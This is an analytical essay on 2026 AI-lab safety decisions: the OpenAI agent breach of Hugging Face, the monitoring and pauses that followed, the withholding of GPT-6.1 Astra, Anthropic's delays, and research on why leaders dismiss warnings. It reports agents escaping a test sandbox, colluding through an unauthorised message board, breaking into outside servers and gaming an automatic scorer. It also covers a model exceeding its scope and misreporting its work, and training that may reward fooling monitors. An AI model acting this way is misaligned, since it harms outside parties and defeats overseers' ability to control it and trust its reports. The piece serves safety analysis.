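Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed executives to say that staff were not properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to stay on schedule. The employees told the New York Times that the company added no further security measures in response, according to DT Next.

Staff had raised similar concerns for months, and some had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company either dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. The article doesn't identify the executives who answered the e-mails. Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

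In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work on tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found ways to pass messages to one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

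Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that joined the attack had already found a way to cheat on the test, and most often joined to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting their answers.

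OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the company's own account that its monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the test.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published reply, he didn't deny that the employees sent the warnings or that executives gave the schedule as their reason.

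This is the best documented of the four refusals because reporters saw the e-mails instead of relying only on people's memories. But the employees remain anonymous, and the Times has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses. More documents may come out. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach and that other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

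### Alerts in the weeks before the breach

There were other warnings besides the employees' e-mails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several signs that staff noticed before the attack but, as OpenAI acknowledges, did not fully act on.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity. The staff who responded traced it to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were using the message board and moving through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

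The agents' activity knocked out part of the system on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had taken control of it, so they shut it down, removed the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses. Hacking tests started again on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

The decision on 27 June was a dismissal, but OpenAI hasn't said that senior leaders made it. It seems to have been an ordinary judgement by people on duty that day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents in early July did not understand how important the message board was, even though another team had seen agents using it in May. So at least some of the leaders who could have kept the tests off may not have had the risk estimate they needed.

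OpenAI published two accounts of these warnings on the same day, and they differ slightly. In the technical report, the company acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to a faster response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which goes further because it admits a mistake.

### Whether the monitoring would have stopped the attack

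OpenAI's own findings give some support to the view that the executives refused a measure that would have prevented the breach. Before July, the company already had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's use of AI for programming, but not on the hacking tests involved in the attack.

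OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have detected the agents' early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also tested a separate system that reviews a model's actions before allowing them, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

There is reason to be careful with the claim about the August system, because OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for. While searching its past records, OpenAI also adjusted its monitor to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. A monitor adjusted in light of a particular case will usually do better on that case than one that wasn't. OpenAI hasn't shown that the version it had in spring would have done as well.

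METR and Redwood Research can't settle the question either. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of safeguards. Nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

An alert also does not stop an attack by itself. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, compared with the one day's notice that OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have given. Staff investigated, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue. After a more serious discovery on 5 July, the company resumed its hacking tests within two days.

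Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor has a 90% chance of noticing an attack in time and that staff who receive its alert have a 50% chance of stopping the test, so monitoring prevents 45% of attacks. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 50%, but a rule requiring staff to stop after every serious alert would raise it to 90%. The events of 27 June suggest that the response to an alert deserved at least as much attention as the monitor. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, among other changes.

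A chain-of-thought monitor might have produced an alert that staff found harder to dismiss. The security tool detected unusual network activity, which can have an innocent explanation, but the agents' written reasoning was much more explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked password-like token, "potentially outside intended scope", and others described the activity as hacking and refused to join in. Someone who read this would probably have stopped the test.

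The Times describes a worry about poor monitoring during tests but not the kind of monitoring the employees wanted, so it is also unclear how closely their request matched what was missing in July. They might have asked for a system that read every agent's reasoning, or for more people to look at the logs each morning. A morning check could have found the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been too slow to stop an agent partway through a break-in.

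The executives' stated reason was that they wanted to release new models on time, but the model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Delaying releases might therefore not have affected the prototype's tests. If the company had agreed to monitor every test of its most capable models, those tests would have been covered.

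The instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers were another possible protection besides monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI reran the hacking test with them and found that they could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems outside their task. These protections already existed, so using them might have cost far less than extending live monitoring. But OpenAI deliberately runs such tests with fewer safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, and a test with these protections in place might not reveal that.

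Close monitoring, with staff ready to stop the test, would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. The evidence doesn't show that the employees asked for exactly this, or that OpenAI could have had it working in time. The executives' answer looks poor even without hindsight because, by the employees' account, it addressed only the schedule. If the executives had replied that the test environment had no route to the internet, staff could have checked, and by late May they would have found that it did.

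### Warnings from security researchers outside OpenAI

OpenAI also responded badly to some outsiders who found weaknesses in its systems. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way to break in with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Stuckey replied in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to messages the New York Times saw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting the flaw.

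In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a ChatGPT flaw that exposed a user's entire private chat history to an attacker who had already compromised the user's computer. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme for such warnings. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500.

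Neither warning required OpenAI to hold back a model or give up a large share of its chips, so the need for large sacrifices can't fully explain a poor response. Both warnings also ended better than the employees' e-mails did, since OpenAI paid the researchers and fixed the problem Wardle reported. Pusateri said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account of having to ask his friends for help.

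## Costly safety requests that AI companies accepted

OpenAI approved much wider monitoring of its models within weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Employees had warned about poor monitoring months earlier, without effect. The company also interrupted some of its most important training, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed delays of their own before the end of the year.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

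OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that right after the breach, the company stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, which was running its most advanced models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

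OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend the monitoring. OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that, according to Sam Altman, the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

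OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In the meantime, it trained at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August but had kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

The 18 August post says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The chips didn't have to sit idle during the pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. Altman said these included a lot of computing power for monitoring and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. So the company mainly gave up time and its engineers' attention.

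Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. Mowshowitz, who collected these statements in his newsletter, concluded that the measures were more than empty talk but less than a full pause. He added that outsiders couldn't tell how painful the measures were, or how much of the work OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

### The bill for wider monitoring

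The monitoring may eventually cost more than the pauses because it has no end date. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. The company also monitors all internal use of Astra with tools. When it released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost".

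OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, which means running a model rather than training it, takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference itself. If the monitored runs use 1,000 chips, the monitors need about 200 more. The increase for the whole company depends on how much of its work the rule covers. If the rule covers half of all inference, monitoring adds about 10% to the company's total inference computing.

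The figure is reminiscent of the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked that the company had now achieved superalignment. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and monitoring today's models differs from researching how to control future ones. Still, OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused that team extra chips, whereas in 2026 they accepted an open-ended cost on their most advanced work.

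The new system also takes staff time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag suspicious activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, by contrast, on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.

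It's less certain how much this improves safety. When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee, warned that if OpenAI shuts down an agent that misbehaves in training but lets the rest of the run continue, training might favour agents that fool the monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had many details to work out.

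Safeguards can also burden people outside the company. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some agencies and businesses from using it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. A full calculation of the kind set out earlier would include those lost repairs as a downside of the safeguard.

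### The September pause

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

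OpenAI used those days to run a more demanding test of its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. Staff fixed the weaknesses and barred training runs from accessing the internet.

One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. An attacker could have exploited it to run code on other people's machines. OpenAI reported the flaw and Brotli's maintainers released a fix, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI.

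After the exercise, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This narrow claim doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the agents missed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

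OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Nobody outside the company had to approve the new safeguards. By November, OpenAI had adopted stage-by-stage safety reviews, which might catch problems before they require an emergency pause, but these reviews are also internal.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

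For example, a customer might ask an agent to repair a program, and the agent might find that it doesn't have permission to open a file it needs. A persistent agent looks for another way instead of giving up. It might work out the missing information from the program's documentation, which the customer would welcome, or use a password it found elsewhere on the computer, which the customer never authorised. Training that rewards an agent only for finishing the job encourages both approaches. If the agent then describes its work badly, the customer may never learn about the password.

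A model can become more capable without becoming less restrained. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. OpenAI apparently made GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent without keeping it within bounds.

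The decision probably cost OpenAI less than a halt to all sales would have. The company had planned to release the model in October and had a successor out in November. In between, it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra business a better model would have brought in.

Withholding a model protects customers and the people they deal with but doesn't remove the danger inside the company. Most of the activity in the July attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Beaumont reports that Jain promised to keep the model safe in OpenAI's own testing as well as in users' hands, but outsiders can't check this the way they can check whether a product is on sale.

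### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The monitoring system in the earlier example needed eight engineers for six weeks, and 150 engineers put in that many hours in less than two days. Not all of this work counts as safety spending, because customers pay for a reliable service and a company would want some of the work done even if its models posed no danger.

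The largest delay came later, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to meet a higher standard of alignment before starting.

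Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These groups may overlap with the 150 engineers, so adding the figures could exaggerate the effort. Anthropic also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

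Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, it would lose nearly half of its lead by waiting six weeks. But the delay didn't take any existing product off the market.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause dangerous training, so that promise can't explain the six-week delay of its latest frontier model. Leaders who have a choice sometimes slow down, and they also decide when to stop waiting. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which Anthropic itself will judge.

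Meta's case is much less informative. In September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An outsider could not judge the cost of the decision without knowing how long the delay lasted and what Meta's staff had asked for.

### What prompted each decision

Leaders might accept an expense because of a staff forecast, a failed test, an incident or outside pressure. Most cases have more than one plausible trigger, so the last column of this table is a matter of judgement.

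| Decision in 2026 | Reported cost | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run until 28 August | Delay to later models | The breach, and signs of misalignment in new models |
| OpenAI monitors tool use in training and tests | About 20% of the inference it monitors | The breach |
| OpenAI adds controls on Astra on 7 August | Paused work and further monitoring | Staff forecast, soon after the breach |
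| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | 11 days | A model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | A missed October release | Failed test |
| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training | Several weeks for some training | Incidents during its own tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Forecast, by the company's account |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Unknown | Unknown |

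Incidents prompted most of the decisions. The monitoring is the clearest example because OpenAI's leaders faced a similar question twice. Before the breach, they said testing had to stay on schedule, and afterwards they accepted both the delay and the extra computing. But the breach wasn't the only change, as the newer models were also more capable. Altman said in August that unreleased ones were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

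AI companies faced plenty of outside pressure, but no decision in the table clearly resulted from that alone. Some of OpenAI's own researchers signed a public petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may not have chosen that date, because the Wall Street Journal had already reported the decision.

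### Whether a forecast was ever enough

OpenAI's precautions over Astra are the hardest case to classify. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and assessments by experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced tighter security and monitoring for Astra and a pause in any internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

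This can reasonably be counted as acting on a forecast, because Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI didn't conclude that the model was Critical until 1 September. The precautions also caused delays, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

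But OpenAI had discovered the breach less than three weeks before. Earlier that week, its technical staff told a security conference that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Isolated test environments and restricted internet access were obvious remedies for what happened in July, so OpenAI would probably have applied them to Astra regardless of the new test results.

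Part of the expense seems to come from the forecast. OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond Astra's training and tests because of the finding, but it hasn't said how much this cost.

Both a recent disaster and a rule gave leaders reason to act on the forecast. To ignore it, they would have had to dispute it or depart from their own framework, which could have put them in breach of SB 53.

An earlier case suggests that a rule alone may not be enough. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking in February, five months before the breach, it chose the reading of its framework that required fewer safeguards. The comparison isn't exact, because a High rating is less alarming than a Critical one and the wording was disputed.

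Companies have acted on forecasts alone when they could still sell the product with precautions in place, as they did in 2025 with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its best model for hacking, and Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative". These precautions took work and may have put off some customers.

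Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the closest example of a company making a large sacrifice because of a forecast. Amodei said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. But Claude had broken into other organisations' systems that same year, and thousands of known security issues are evidence of present weakness as well as future risk. It is also unclear who made the forecast. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. The delay shows a leader accepting an estimate from his staff only if they persuaded him of this, and he may have reached that view himself.

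### Reputation, share sales and self-interest

OpenAI and Anthropic both had reasons to look careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Scepticism about their caution predates the summer's pauses. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasted the companies' warnings with their subsequent decisions to release bigger models and file for share sales.

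A delay doesn't necessarily lower a company's share price. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99 on the news of its pretraining delay. Six days earlier, in early trading, they had fallen below their offer price for the first time. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise can't show that investors liked the delay. If they did, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose money for safety. Anthropic had already completed its share sale by then, so it can't have hoped the delay would raise the sale price.

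OpenAI's pauses were short, as sceptics can also point out, but a pause meant to give engineers time should end when they finish the work. Whether the company would have stayed paused if the safeguards had failed their tests matters more, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for that. The monitoring is better evidence of commitment because OpenAI must pay for it every time it runs the models the rule covers.

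A simpler explanation is that the companies acted out of self-interest, which doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called OpenAI "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". A company doesn't want models that break out of their test environments, because they disrupt its research and expose it to lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly. It even applies to Anthropic's security work, because a model's weights are among the company's most valuable property.

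Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument but objects that OpenAI had long taken less care than even a selfish company should. He thinks that moving towards that level of care under pressure is an improvement and deserves some credit. He is similarly cautious about Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

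In the earlier example, the company refused a $500 million measure because nearly all of the benefit went to other people. It isn't clear that any of the accepted expenses had benefits that went so largely to others. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities may come closest, because OpenAI turns away paying customers to protect strangers, but the limits also protect it from blame for an attack. The companies may well care about strangers too, but these decisions can't show how much they would pay to protect strangers when the companies themselves had little to lose.

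### What employees said in November

Many people inside the companies remained worried after these measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

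Better evidence might persuade an executive who doesn't grasp the risk, but not one who accepts the risk estimate and puts profits first. In public, at least, the leaders sound as alarmed as their staff. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei called for a slowdown. If they mean it, their disagreement with staff is more likely to be about how much to give up for safety than about whether the danger is real.

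An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay to pretraining and said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson addressed the charge that executives misjudge the danger, and both replies leave the companies free to decide how much slowing is enough.

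The employees also disagreed with one another. According to Mills, some thought researchers could still find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and stop releasing them to the public. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A six-week delay does not meet the main request of staff who want training to stop. Staff who think the models can still be controlled have more reason to welcome it, if the engineers can do the work in that time.

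## Why leaders accept or dismiss an estimate

The Hugging Face breach explains why OpenAI's executives came to accept the cost of better monitoring, but not why the earlier warning didn't persuade them. Researchers have found several reasons why people in charge reject good advice. They mostly studied students and middle managers at ordinary companies, so their results can only suggest why an AI executive dismissed a warning.

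### Power and advice

People with power depend less on others, so they may feel less need of anyone's help. They may also trust their own judgment more, and confident people are slower to change their minds. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested both ideas in four studies, three of which measured how far people moved towards advice:

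weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an executive thinks the live monitoring in the earlier example will take two weeks, and the safety team says six. If she settles on four weeks, she has given the team's advice a weight of 0.5. If she settles on three, the weight is 0.25.

In one experiment, 254 adults guessed how much money was in three jars of coins. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Afterward, they saw another person's guesses and could change their own. People who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. In another experiment, 126 undergraduates estimated university tuition fees, and the weight was 0.19 for those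 with high power and 0.25 for those with low power.

These differences are small. In the monitoring example, the executive and her team started four weeks apart, and the differences would change her final estimate by about two days. The larger problem is that even people without power moved only about a quarter of the way toward the other person's estimate. Two equally well-informed people should usually give each other's estimates a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway. If the team's typical error is half the size of the executive's, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the team's estimate is 0.8, which would bring her to just over five weeks.

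The evidence that power makes final judgments worse is weaker. In the tuition experiment, the high-power students' final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power students' by $8,748, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.086). The low-power students did come significantly closer to the accuracy they would have achieved by always averaging their guess with the advice.

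See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had jobs. Each person rated their own power at work, and about four of their colleagues rated how willing they were to take advice. On six-point scales, each extra point of power went with a 0.05-point lower rating for taking advice, after adjusting for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together and whether they thought the person was a good leader. At that rate, people with the highest possible power rating would score a quarter of a point lower on taking advice than people with the lowest. Without the adjustments, the relationship was not statistically significant.

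*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports much larger effects from a similar writing task. In an experiment with 132 students and jars of coins, the high-power group gave advice a weight of 0.14 and the low-power group 0.63. In another experiment, with 199 students, the researchers told some students that their adviser had been in the top 5% of performers. The high-power students ignored these experts completely in 56% of their judgments, compared with 6.7% for the low-power students. The high-power students also felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert. In a further experiment, high-power people listened more to experts than to novices if the researchers had first made them feel cooperative.

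This would be very relevant to a safety team, because the team's expertise might provoke the executive it was meant to persuade. But Harvard concluded that one of the three researchers, Francesca Gino, had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind her papers, lists her as having helped collect the data for all four of these experiments. The website publishes co-authors' answers without checking them, and her involvement doesn't show that anything is wrong with the results. Still, the gap between the groups in the coin experiment was more than five times as large as the one See and colleagues found, so it is safer to rely on See and colleagues' smaller figures.

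The findings of both papers may also not apply to the head of an AI company. The studies included hardly any chief executives or heads of state, although See and Morrison's *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, a summary from New York University's business school, applies the findings to "CEOs or presidents of countries". The people in the workplace survey were 28 years old on average and had seven direct reports. In the experiments, people spent a few minutes remembering a time when they had power. A chief executive has power for years, so she may feel its effects more strongly, or she may have learned from expensive mistakes when to listen.

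The experiments also assigned power at random, so the people who felt powerful knew no more than anyone else. A chief executive, however, may have got her job because her judgment is unusually good. That would give her some reason to trust her judgment about what customers want, for example, but less reason to trust it about how an AI agent might escape from a test.

### Challenging the plan

A manager may also react to what a request implies about her. Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean raising a problem or proposal with someone who can act on it. They call voice supportive if it defends current practice and challenging if it tries to change that practice. A request to postpone a release is nearly always challenging, and the manager who receives it may have chosen the date herself.

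Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. The Institute for Public Relations summarises the three studies in *Upward Communication*. The first covered 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played managers, read suggestions from an employee, and saw the challenging employee as less loyal and more threatening. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small bookstore chain would supply its new music department, and the challengers again received less support and lower ratings.

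The restaurant study can't show that challenging voice caused the low ratings, since employees who were already doing badly may have had more complaints. The experiments handle that problem better, but they used invented companies, so nobody's career was at risk. A challenging suggestion also usually asks for a bigger change than a supportive one, so a manager who is slower to accept it isn't necessarily being defensive. Other research has found that speaking up can help an employee, because managers value attempts to improve things. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* tries to reconcile these conflicting results.

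A good relationship with the boss may not do much to get a safety team's estimate accepted. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study in which, contrary to the researchers' expectations, employees who were close to their managers did not raise more concerns about risk, and the managers were not more receptive. So an executive's friendly relations with the safety team don't show that she would hear about a danger or act on it.

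Staff can sometimes present a request that challenges a plan as support for a policy the leaders approved. For example, a team could say "our safety framework requires monitoring before these tests" instead of attacking a colleague's plan by saying "this release date is reckless." The cost and the delay are the same either way. This only works if the company has a suitable rule, and leaders may read it differently, as OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. Staff who soften a warning too much may also fail to convey how serious it is.

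### Insecure managers

A manager may reject advice because power has made her overconfident, but she may also reject it because she doubts her own ability. If she doubts herself, an employee's suggestion can feel like evidence that she isn't doing her job properly. She can avoid that feeling by not asking for suggestions, or by deciding that the employee who made one is incompetent.

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers at a multinational oil and gas company who had little confidence in their ability to manage asked employees for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In a second study, they used a role-playing exercise to make some participants doubt their competence as managers. These participants were less inclined to ask for input and were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, apparently because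 they felt defensive.

This doesn't contradict the findings on power, because people can have a lot of authority and still doubt that they deserve it, as a successful researcher who suddenly has to manage hundreds of people might. But founders who have built some of the world's most valuable companies may have few such doubts, so the finding probably applies better to the managers between them and the safety team. These managers can stop an estimate before a senior leader sees it, which is one reason to let safety staff report directly to the board.

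### Near misses

A company that takes a risk and escapes harm can easily conclude that the risk was small. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in the third. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed.

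Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when there was a chance of severe weather. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier near misses took more risks. They were given the same odds as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them. The participants included NASA staff as well as students, so experience with dangerous projects doesn't seem to remove the bias. The decisions were hypothetical, however.

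Leaders can underestimate risk if they treat a near miss as just another harmless run. Suppose a test environment is equally likely to be sound or leaky. In a leaky environment, 20% of test runs end in a break-in and 40% in a near miss. In a sound one, the figures are 1% and 5%. A near miss is eight times as common in the leaky environment, so after seeing one, leaders should raise the chance that theirs is leaky from 50% to 89%. A leader who records only that the run did no harm would lower it to 45%. She would then put the chance of a break-in on the next run at about 9%, instead of about 18%.

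However, a near miss can be good news if a safeguard stopped the accident, so leaders need to ask what prevented the harm. If a monitor catches an agent trying to leave the test environment and staff shut it down, the company has learned that the monitor can work. An escape that happens to cause no harm shows only that the test environment is not secure.

OpenAI found in late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, and its hacking tests continued. This resembles the pattern Dillon and Tinsley found, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI treated the escape as reassuring.

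### Vague warnings and precise measurements

A leader can compare a number with a target, put it in a presentation and cite it later if someone questions her decision. A tester's feeling that something is wrong is much harder to use in these ways, even when the tester is right.

OpenAI gave a clear example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

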